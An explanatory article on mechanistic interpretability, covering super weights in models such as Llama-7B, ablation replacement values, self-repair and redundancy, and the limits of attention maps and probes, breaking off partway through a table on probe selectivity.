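# Components that are critical to a model yet have no interpretable function

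## When is a part of a model critical, and when is it explained?

Llama-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, has about seven billion learned numbers, called weights. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set just one of these weights to zero, and the model produced gibberish.

Interpretability research tries to work out what the parts of a trained neural network do. Its methods have convincingly explained some parts but not others, and some of the unexplained parts matter a great deal to the model. This is a practical problem as well as a scientific one, because researchers also hope to use interpretability to inspect models for hidden behaviour or objectives. An inspector who can't explain a part that the model depends on has to decide how much the missing explanation should affect their assessment of the model.

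### One token's path through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes the version used in the Llama family, which has strongly influenced later open models such as Qwen and Mistral.

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table called the embedding then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-7B). This vector is the initial value of the token's residual stream, a vector to which every layer adds its output. Each coordinate of the stream is called a channel.

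Llama-7B has 32 layers, each made up of an attention block and then a feed-forward block. Neither block overwrites the stream. If $h$ is the token's vector on entering a block and $F$ is the block's computation, the vector on leaving is

$$h' = h + F(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)).$$

Blocks only add to the stream, so a value from an early block stays there until a later block adds something that cancels it.

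RMSNorm is short for root mean square normalisation, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a simpler replacement for an earlier method. It divides each entry by the typical size of the whole vector and multiplies the result by a learned gain $g_i$:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)_i = \frac{h_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_j^2}}\; g_i ,$$

where $n$ is the number of channels. Multiplying the whole vector by ten makes no difference to the result, because the denominator grows tenfold too. One very large entry makes a big difference. With all gains set to one, the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) comes out as it went in, while (1, 1, 1, 1000) has a root mean square of about 500 and comes out as roughly (0.002, 0.002, 0.002, 2). The first three channels still hold their old values in the stream, but the next block receives almost nothing from them.

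The attention block moves information between tokens using several heads that work in parallel, 32 per layer in Llama-7B. Each head multiplies each token's normalised vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then scores each token's query against that token's own key and the key of each earlier token, by taking the dot product and dividing by the square root of the head's dimension. The softmax function turns a token's scores into attention weights by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Scores of 3, 0 and 0 become weights of 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. The weights always sum to one, so the head must assign the full weight even when no earlier token helps with the prediction. The first token in a text can attend only to itself, so that weight is exactly one.

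The head uses its attention weights to average the values, and a further matrix maps the outputs of all the heads into the stream. An attention map is a table of these weights, with one row for each token and one column for each token it can draw on. It leaves out the values, so it doesn't show the content that the head moves.

The feed-forward block treats each token separately. It expands the normalised vector into a wider set of intermediate values, called neurons, of which Llama-7B has 11,008 per block. In Llama, two matrices each produce a number for every neuron. The block passes one number through a smooth gating function and multiplies the result by the other. A last matrix, the down-projection, then carries the neurons' values back to the stream. Its entry in row *k* and column *i* sets how strongly neuron *i* writes into channel *k*. The weight that Yu and colleagues deleted is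 one such entry. It links neuron 7,003 of an early layer to channel 3,968, according to coordinates published by Apple, whose researchers took part in the work.

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector once more and multiplies it by a final matrix. This gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Training adjusts the weights so that the token that really comes next receives a high probability. Perplexity measures how well this has worked. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

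$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\right),$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/256, its fourth root is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4, the same as for a model that divides its probability evenly among four candidates every time. Lower is better. A model that spread its probability evenly over all 32,000 tokens of Llama 2's vocabulary would have a perplexity of 32,000, and confident mistakes can push the figure higher still.

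### Critical to which model, and by what measure?

A component is any part of a network that a researcher can alter on its own: a weight, an activation (a value the network computes for a particular input), a channel, a neuron, an attention head or a layer. The standard test of a component's importance is ablation, in which researchers replace its value with something uninformative, such as zero, and measure the change in the output. A component is critical if removing it by a stated method sharply worsens the trained model's output. Whether it counts as critical also depends on how researchers measure the output.

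A weight can look critical on one measure and not on another. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed two weights in OLMo-7B, and its perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles rose from 9.59 to 42,024. Its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-option science questions, fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, well above the roughly 25% expected from guessing. On the ARC-Easy results alone, the two weights would look useful but not critical. The paper's explanation, which seems right, is that ARC-Easy checks only which of four fixed answers has the lowest perplexity, and that ranking can survive damage that ruins freely generated text. In the smaller OLMo-1B the two measures agree, with perplexity rising from 13.09 to 47,951 and accuracy falling from 60.6% to 27.0%.

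A component's size is a poor guide to its importance. Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the largest down-projection weights in five other models without meaningfully changing perplexity or accuracy. The largest weights in one of the five, Qwen2.5-1.5B, are bigger than those in OLMo-1B (1.20 against 0.83). Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the super-weight effect is not universal, but this is slightly stronger than the experiment supports. The damaging coordinates came from a search for activation spikes and the harmless ones from a ranking by size, so the five models may have critical weights that the ranking missed.

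How a component is removed also matters. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found that, surprisingly, fixing a unit of an image classifier at its average value did more harm than fixing it at zero. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a parallel in neuroscience. Suddenly silencing a song region in a zebra finch's brain disrupts singing at once, yet birds with a permanent lesion there recover their song. The sudden silencing disturbs the circuits downstream, and this disturbance is easy to mistake for the loss of something the region itself contributed.

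Finally, an ablation tests a finished network, whose other weights have adapted to the removed component. Such a test cannot show whether the network needed to develop the component's property during training, as *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) argues about single units in image networks. The weight that Yu and colleagues deleted feeds an extremely large activation, and most models of this design develop such activations. Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch with an extra normalisation step at the end of each block. Its largest activation reached 520, against 3,818 in the standard design, and its perplexity was slightly better (9.8 against 10.1). A trained model can therefore depend on something that a model with a different design does not need.

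### Four senses of "explained"

Showing that a component is critical does not show what it does. Jonas and Kording (2017) demonstrated this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* using the processor of an early Atari games console, which engineers understand at every level. In a simulation, they removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three video games. Removing the transistor made no difference in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. In the remaining cases, it stopped only some of the games. It would be wrong to call one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor", because the transistors implement simple operations such as addition, and one game uses an operation that another does not. Hu and colleagues describe the same gap in neural networks as the difference between causal relevance, which ablation can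 establish, and causal role.

Researchers call a component explained when they can answer any one of four questions, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

| Sense | Question | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Response | What does the component respond to? | The inputs that give it high values; probes |
| Effect | What does its output change? | Ablating or amplifying it and measuring the model's output |
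| Mechanism | How do the weights produce its behaviour? | Tracing the computation through the weights |
| Origin | Why did training make it? | Training again with a changed design, data or optimiser |

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. If a probe succeeds, the information is present, but Hu and colleagues stress that the model may not use it. A probe's accuracy does not necessarily reflect how important the property is to the model's behaviour.

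Biologists have long made similar distinctions. In 1963 Niko Tinbergen separated the function of an animal's behaviour from its mechanism, its development in the individual and its evolution. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies these distinctions to whole AI systems. Function means the purpose a machine serves, and evolution includes the incentives that shaped the dominant models. For a single component, the four senses in the table are more useful.

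Two examples from *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) show that a component can have one sort of explanation and lack another. Both come from Google's Gemma 2 models, studied with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few learned directions, called features, plus an error term. One feature in layer 8 responds strongly to the word "primary", but amplifying it moderately did not steer the text towards that word, and amplifying it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had just appeared. A feature in layer 22 has a clear effect but a less obvious response. Amplifying it by the right amount makes the model write fluently about someone's hair, yet the tokens that most activate it are not the hair-related tokens it promotes. The mechanism and origin of both features remain unexplained.

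In image classifiers, too, a unit's response is a poor guide to the effect of removing it. Morcos and colleagues scored each unit's selectivity from 0 to 1 by how far its average activity for the class that activated it most exceeded its activity for all other classes. They then compared this score with the damage from removing the unit. The correlation was near zero (0.095) in a network that reads handwritten digits. It was −0.428 in one that sorts small photographs, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. *Selectivity considered harmful* describes a later study that confirmed the result for single units but found signs that selectivity helps when many units are removed cumulatively, perhaps because several units do the same job. The single-unit result may therefore not hold for groups.

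Researchers have studied the origin of components least. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that interpretability research has generally prioritized describing what trained networks have learned over explaining why such mechanisms form. This is presumably partly because retraining is expensive. A component's origin may also be uninteresting, because training can produce a structure as a by-product of a design choice, and other parts of the network can then come to rely on it.

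### What "no interpretable function" reports

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that researchers often fail to assign a role to neurons, parameters and attention heads. When researchers write that a component has no interpretable function, they are usually reporting that particular tests failed to find one. For example, the inputs that activate the component had nothing obvious in common, or a probe recovered no property of interest. Most such tests look for content that a person would recognise, but a component can do precise work without such content.

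Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, tested whether the ten tokens that a feature most promotes belong together, as "cold", "ice" and "freezer" do. On average across the layers of Gemma-2-9B, about 26% of features passed. The exact share is only a rough guide because it depends on cutoffs that Liu and Deng set after inspecting examples, but it is fair to say that a large majority failed. A feature that fails can still affect the model by changing the queries or keys of the next attention layer, and so which tokens a head attends to, without corresponding to any particular word in the input or output. Arad and colleagues found that features in the middle layers of Gemma 2 tend to score low both as detectors of particular tokens and as promoters of them.

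A constant activation is even harder to detect with these tests. Suppose an activation equals 50 on every input. No kind of text activates it more than any other, and a probe can't use it to distinguish nouns from verbs or true sentences from false ones. Now suppose a later neuron switches on when its total input exceeds zero, and that input is the sum of the 50, a fixed −48 and a signal that varies between −5 and 5. The neuron switches on whenever the signal exceeds −2. If the 50 is removed, the total never rises above −43 and the neuron stays off whatever the signal is.

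That activation has a simple function. It acts as a bias, the fixed offset that engineers often build into networks. Sun and colleagues reach a similar view of the very large activations in Llama and Qwen models, which they call "implicit parameters". After normalisation, these activations give nearly the same vector whatever the text. This supporting role is as real as detecting a word, even though it has no subject matter for a probe to find. An ablation can also miss this role. Replacing the 50 with zero shuts the later neuron down, but replacing it with its average over many inputs changes nothing, because that average is also 50.

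## How can an ablation overstate or hide a component's importance?

The result of an ablation can depend on the value that replaces the component's activation, and an unnatural value, such as a constant 50, can overstate the component's importance. An ablation can also understate importance, because the rest of the network sometimes compensates for the missing component.

### Four replacement values

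Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all replace a component's value with one that carries no information about the current input. Zero ablation uses zero. Mean ablation uses the component's average over many inputs, often with a separate average for each token position. Resample ablation uses the component's value on another, randomly chosen input. Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson (2024) introduced in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, uses the constant that does the least damage.

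Suppose that a unit's value has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and that this value is also the model's output. The loss is the squared difference from what the intact model would have produced. Fixing the unit at a constant $a$ then adds, on average,

$$(10-a)^2 + 0.1^2 .$$

The first term is the drop in performance from moving the unit away from its usual level. The other is the drop from losing its small variations from one input to the next.

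| Replacement | Question | Added loss |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | What if the component contributed nothing, not even its usual level? | 100.01 |
| Mean | How much do its departures from the usual level matter? | 0.01 |
| Resample | What if it had a realistic value that belongs to another input? | 0.02 |
| Optimal | How well can the model do with the best fixed value? | 0.01 |

Resampling increases the loss twice as much as mean ablation because the borrowed value adds its own random variation. The model depends on the unit's average value but very little on how the unit varies around it. Someone who saw only the 100.01 might look for important information in the unit, and someone who saw only the 0.01 might think the model could work without it.

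For most components, the mean is close to zero. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) plotted the values that attention heads produce just before their output matrix. Most had a roughly symmetric distribution around zero, though a minority were centred elsewhere or had two peaks. Replacing a random half of these values in Mistral 7B with their means cut next-token accuracy from 60.05% to 49.71%, and replacing them with zeros cut it to 48.03%. Resampling cut it much further, to between 17.93% and 27.01%. However, the resampled values came from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, so this was probably a harsher test than swapping values between ordinary texts.

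Pochinkov and colleagues also tried replacing each unit's activation with its most frequent value. This did the least damage in Mistral. In RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, it did more damage than replacing with zero once they had ablated 90% of the units, so no single replacement is the least damaging in every case. The choice matters most for components with a large constant value, such as the very large activations in LLaMA2, where zero and mean replacement lead to opposite conclusions about importance.

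### Lost information and unnatural values

In the worked example, the mean was also the best constant. Li and Janson show that this holds when the loss is squared error and the rest of the model uses the value linearly, which is rarely the case in a language model. Suppose a unit equals +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half, and the next step squares it. The result is always 1, so the unit gives the model no information about the input. Mean ablation would still do damage, because it sets the unit to 0, a value it never has, and so changes the result from 1 to 0.

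Something similar may explain why Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their averages harmed image classifiers more than fixing them at zero. If a unit is inactive on most inputs, its average is a value it seldom takes.

Optimal ablation searches for the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{X}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M(X;a),\, M(X)\big)\big],$$

where $M(X)$ is the intact model's output on input $X$, $M(X;a)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. There is no general formula for $a^*$. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, the same procedure that trains networks.

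Replacing a component's output can do harm in two ways. Deletion is the loss of information about the input. Spoofing occurs when the replacement misleads later layers, either by making the input look like a different one or by conflicting with everything else those layers receive.

For example, suppose a model relies on a single component to tell two inputs apart. Without that component's information, the best it can do is give each answer a probability of one half, for a loss of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If a researcher instead replaces the component's value with its value on the other input, the model becomes certain of the wrong answer and its loss is infinite. Both interventions remove the same information, but the swap also supplies false information.

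No replacement that is independent of the input can give a lower average loss than the best constant, $a^*$, because a random replacement's expected loss is an average of the losses from constants. Li and Janson therefore attribute any loss above the level $a^*$ gives to spoofing.

They measured the difference in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, a task in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". They ablated each of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward blocks in turn, and measured the change in the predicted probabilities by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The average was 0.0584 for zero ablation, 0.0559 for resampling, 0.0405 for the mean and only 0.0035 for the optimal constant. For the median component, the optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero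 and 33.0% as much as the mean. Most of the damage from the older methods on this task came from the choice of replacement.

The choice of replacement value also changes which components look most important. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the one from counterfactual ablation, which takes the component's value from the same prompt with different names and so keeps everything else natural. The correlation with the counterfactual ranking was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

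Optimal ablation can still understate a component's importance. In the worked example, it would count the extra 100 from zeroing the unit as spoofing, even though the model needs the 10. A component that supplies a fixed offset will always look unimportant under optimal ablation, because the best constant to replace it with is the offset itself. Li and Janson also did not ablate the first position in each prompt, even in their zero ablations. They reasoned that its values are the same for every input and so belong to the structure of the model. That is sensible for finding where information flows, but it would be a bad choice for studying very large activations, which often occur at the first token.

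Replacing a component's output with a well-chosen constant might also make the model use a mechanism it doesn't normally rely on for the task. Li and Janson acknowledge this but doubt that models have many such mechanisms for complex tasks, since redundancy would waste capacity. But experiments on self-repair suggest that models have quite a lot of redundancy.

### Self-repair

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's output raises the logit of the model's preferred token, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much that logit changes when researchers replace the layer's output and let later layers respond. The total effect should normally be at least as large, because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

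"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" reports tests of a seven-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. The researchers replaced one layer's output at the last token with that layer's outputs from 15 other prompts, and repeated this for each layer. In most layers, the total effect of the replacement was smaller than the layer's direct effect. In one example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer after they ablated attention layer 18. Late feed-forward blocks, which usually lower the preferred token's logit, also lowered it less.

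In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit, so ablation alone would have underestimated the importance of those layers by roughly a factor of three. At layer 23 of 32, a straight-line fit to the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches units off during training, which earlier researchers had suspected as the cause.

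Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for the same effect in single heads and on ordinary text. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, they define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

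In one study, researchers resampled each attention head in several families of models, using a million tokens of training text for Pythia-1B, an open model. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so resampling the head improved the prediction.

Part of the explanation is surprisingly mundane. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream's values smaller overall, so the divisor in the final normalisation falls from $S$ to some smaller $S'$ and every remaining contribution grows:

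$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Rescaling adds 0.30 to the existing logit and removing the head subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. The 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution, even though no other component behaves differently. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but warn against treating the figure as precise. Zero ablation tends to change the scale most, which is one reason they advise against it.

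Rushing and Nanda traced another part of self-repair to individual neurons. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. In Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. Different prompts tended to involve different neurons. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

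### Does the network react to the damage?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue instead in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that apparent self-repair comes from a balance that already exists in the undamaged model. They asked Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B whether short statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers then moved these neurons' activations in steps between their values on a true statement and on a matching false one.

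They describe each step by a dose $\lambda$. A dose of 1 leaves a neuron at its normal value, 0 puts it midway, and −1 gives it the value from the opposite statement. They then measured how much a later unit contributed to the correct answer and found that, within this range, its contribution was close to a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = c + \gamma\lambda .$$

Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of them, meaning that they contribute more as the original signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 units counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted two doses in between fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. If a backup had switched on only after a failure, its contribution would have stayed flat and then jumped.

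Zeroing a neuron can change its signal greatly in one particular direction, even when the researcher means only to remove the neuron. Suppose a neuron has a value of 6 on a true statement and 4 on the false version. On the same scale, setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −5, well past the value for "false". Setting it to zero on the false statement gives a dose of +5, which strengthens the correct signal.

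Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate. The figures don't necessarily conflict, since the experiments used different tasks, components and measures. The claim to have found a single explanation for self-repair still seems premature. It rests mainly on one true-or-false task, and on units chosen because they promote or suppress words about truth or falsity.

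Measurements made without any ablation also suggest that newer models counteract their own components. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream on ordinary text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. The average cosine similarity, which is −1 for exactly opposite vectors and 0 for unrelated ones, was about −0.2. In OLMo 7B, the pattern appeared about a fifth of the way through training. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) later measured a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B, between −0.13 and −0.14. If a layer normally cancels part of the previous layer's output, deleting the previous layer also removes the cancellation, so the net loss understates what the deleted layer was contributing.

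Self-repair is not universal. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that it is limited for heads that attend to the previous token or continue a repeated sequence. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers removed the circuit they had found for the concept of animacy and ran the same search again. They found almost no replacement in any of the four models, although the search could have missed one spread across a very large number of connections. Self-repair can also change with training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair of one head in the name task grew as researchers fine-tuned the model on that task.

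### When removing either unit costs nothing

Redundancy can completely hide a component's importance. Suppose two units each output 1 when a prompt contains a certain name, and a later neuron outputs their sum or 1, whichever is smaller. Setting either unit to zero lowers the sum from 2 to 1, so the neuron still outputs 1, as it does in the intact model. Setting both to zero makes it output 0, and the information about the name is lost. A ranking based on single ablations would put these units at the bottom, next to units with no connection to the output.

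*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general limitation of scores based on measurements of the intact model. It constructs a backup that does nothing until another component fails, and an irrelevant unit that never does anything. Both have the same activations, gradients and ablation effect in the intact model, so no score based on these measurements can tell them apart.

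An ablation can hide a component's importance when other components compensate for its removal. In GPT-2 small, three "name-mover" heads copy the correct name to the output in the name task. The model's margin, the correct name's logit minus the other name's, is normally 2.57. Removing all three heads lowers it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

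The backups' combined direct contribution was already 0.57 before the ablation and rose to 1.68 after it, growing gradually as Gong and colleagues removed more of the name-movers. This pattern fits the graded response in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* better than a sudden switch from inactive to active. Seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test in this task also followed their straight-line rule, all with negative slopes.

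To find backups, Gong and colleagues ablate each candidate head once in the intact model and once with the name-movers removed, then rank the candidates by how much the effect of ablation increases. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The number of tests is manageable because it grows in proportion to the number of candidates, but the researcher must already know which components to remove first.

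Without that knowledge, ruling out hidden redundancy would require testing every combination of components, which is impractical in a large model. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Llama-7B has 352,256 feed-forward neurons, which form about 62 billion pairs. Testing pairs would not be enough, because some sets of neurons matter only when many are missing at once.

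### Checks for a claim that a component is critical

Researchers should try several replacement values, including zero, a mean or optimal constant, and values from other ordinary inputs. If only zero does serious damage, the model probably depends on the component's constant level. If all of them do, it probably depends on information about the particular input. Researchers can also check whether rescaling caused the result by repeating the test with the normalisation divisors fixed at their usual values. When Gong and colleagues did this, the backups stood out more clearly, and a randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 98% of the time, so rescaling had not created their result.

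Removing components jointly matters most when ablating one alone does little. Self-repair casts doubt on a finding that a component is dispensable, at least until researchers have removed it along with its likely backups, but not on a finding that removing one weight wrecks a model. Researchers can also hold later components at their normal outputs to see how much of the result comes from those components' response. When Gong and colleagues froze the eight known backups this way after removing the name-movers, the margin fell by a further 0.57, so the change in the backups' outputs had been supporting the answer.

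A number like 0.57 needs a comparison with random components. Freezing eight randomly chosen heads caused a loss of 0.27, with an uncertainty of 0.37, so a small loss from such a test would mean very little. Matching only the number of components may not be enough, because some random sets barely affect the model. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name-movers in depth, damage to the task and overall effect on the output. Removing these sets instead of the name-movers did not help find the backups. The success rate was 40%, compared with 50% for guessing. For a single weight, a comparable control would be other weights of similar size in the same matrix.

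Finally, researchers should use more than one measure of damage, because a single measure can mislead, as it did for the two weights in OLMo-7B. Gong and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to complete the name-mover circuit with eight extra heads. Choosing the heads with the largest effects after the name-movers were removed brought the circuit's response closer to the full model's than their own method did (a gap of 0.18 against 0.24). But removing those heads along with the name-movers changed the model's predictions on unrelated text more than three times as much, which suggests that many of them were important in general rather than backups for this task.

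## Why do attention patterns and probes miss what some essential components do?

Attention maps, probes and lists of top-activating examples don't measure the effect of removing a component, so a component can be essential without standing out in any of them.

### The dispute over attention maps

Researchers used to present attention maps as explanations fairly freely. If a model that judged film reviews put most of its attention on "waste", that word seemed to be the reason it judged a review negative. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this assumption, mainly on a type of model that predates transformers. It had a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word in both directions, followed by a single attention layer.

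"Attention is not Explanation" ranked the words of each text by attention weight and compared this ranking with one based on the gradient, which measures how sensitive the prediction is to a word, and one based on how much deleting the word changed the prediction. On Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, attention in a recurrent network scored about 0.37 against the gradient and 0.30 against deletion for a large set of film reviews. In a simpler network that processes each word separately, agreement with the gradient rose to about 0.65. Agreement was probably lower in the recurrent network because its vector for each word also contains information about the surrounding words, so attention to a position is not attention to that word alone. The same is true in a transformer after its first attention block.

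Next, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network fixed and changed only the attention weights. Shuffling them at random often made little difference. In the review with "waste", the median change in the prediction was 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while moving the prediction by no more than 0.01. For many texts, they found weights close to the maximum possible distance from the originals. One such set for the same review concentrated on the word "was". Among the exceptions was a network that detected diabetes from hospital notes. Changing the weights in positive cases did change its answer, perhaps because a few words in those notes are decisive.

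Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that this search was too easy. The film reviews average 179 words and the prediction is a single number, so many different sets of weights will produce the same number. Jain and Wallace had also found a separate set of weights for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests of their own.

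They first forced the network to attend equally to every word. On two news-sorting tasks, this barely lowered the F1 score, an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect. It fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on one task and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. They dropped these tasks because attention can hardly explain predictions that a model makes about as well without it. They then trained eight networks from different random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the attention weights already varied a lot between these networks, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less striking.

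Their third test trained a whole network to match the original's predictions while attending to different words. This worked on the four remaining tasks, though the alternatives were less extreme than those found one text at a time. Finally, they gave fixed attention weights to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews it scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights that it learned itself and 0.905 with the original recurrent network's weights, but only 0.700 with weights from the network trained to attend differently. The original attention therefore did contain useful information about which words mattered. (On one task, which involved types of anaemia, the alternative weights worked just as well.)

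The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its answer. They accept that researchers shouldn't treat attention as the one faithful explanation, given the alternative attention weights they were able to train. How easily attention can be manipulated also seems to depend on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training method failed to produce alternative attention weights when the task was question answering or judging whether one sentence follows from another.

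*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes how researchers have moved from looking at attention maps to removing heads and measuring the damage, while still using the maps to form hypotheses.

### Attention weight times value

Attention maps also leave out the values, which matter as much as the weights. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output for token $i$ as

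$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j),$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight on token $j$, and $f(x_j)$ is that token's vector after the head's value and output matrices have transformed it. A token's contribution is the product of the two.

Suppose a head attends to three tokens, and its output has just two channels.

| Token | Attention | Transformed vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
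| Separator | 0.90 | (0.01, 0) | (0.009, 0) |
| "film" | 0.07 | (0, 10) | (0, 0.70) |
| "dull" | 0.03 | (10, 0) | (0.30, 0) |

The output is (0.309, 0.70). The separator receives 90% of the attention but supplies less than 1% of the combined length of the contributions. Someone reading the attention map would conclude that the head mostly passes on information from the separator, when it passes on almost none.

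The separator could still matter a great deal. Without it, softmax would divide its 90% of the attention between the other two tokens in proportion to their existing weights, which would become 0.7 and 0.3. The output would be (3, 7), about ten times as large. A token that takes a large share of attention regardless of its meaning is called an attention sink. Neither its attention weight nor the size of its contribution shows this effect on the output.

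Kobayashi and colleagues studied BERT, a 2018 transformer with 144 heads, on 992 Wikipedia passages. For separator tokens, the attention weight and the length of the transformed vector had a correlation of −0.69, so high attention tended to go with a short vector. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06. This supports an earlier suggestion that BERT's heads attend to the separator when they have nothing useful to add.

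The researchers also tested their measure on a model that translates German into English. They used attention to match each English word with its German counterpart, and compared the results with matches that people had made. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% using attention weights alone and 25.0% using the length of each contribution, a modest improvement. But a contribution's length doesn't show what later layers do with it.

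Attention weights are still a poor guide to behaviour in newer models. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tests instructions that tell a model not to use a particular word. In the cases where the word was most likely to appear, attention was almost the same whether or not the model obeyed. The words "do not" received 0.6% of the attention either way, and the forbidden word received 1.2% when the model obeyed and 1.1% when it failed. These are averages over many heads, so they could hide a difference in a few of them. In a much smaller experiment, with 36 matched cases, *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of message inserted into a model's context. The kind that received the most attention had no effect on the model's behaviour, and the only kind that had an effect received less.

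### Readable but unused

A probe can succeed because the model encodes a property or because the probe has learned the task by itself. To tell these apart, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) uses a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag from 1 to 45, to match the 45 real part-of-speech tags. "Cat" might be tagged 17 in every sentence. Because the tags are random, a language model would not encode them, so the probe has to memorise them. The paper defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

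They tested several probes on ELMo, an early language model.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

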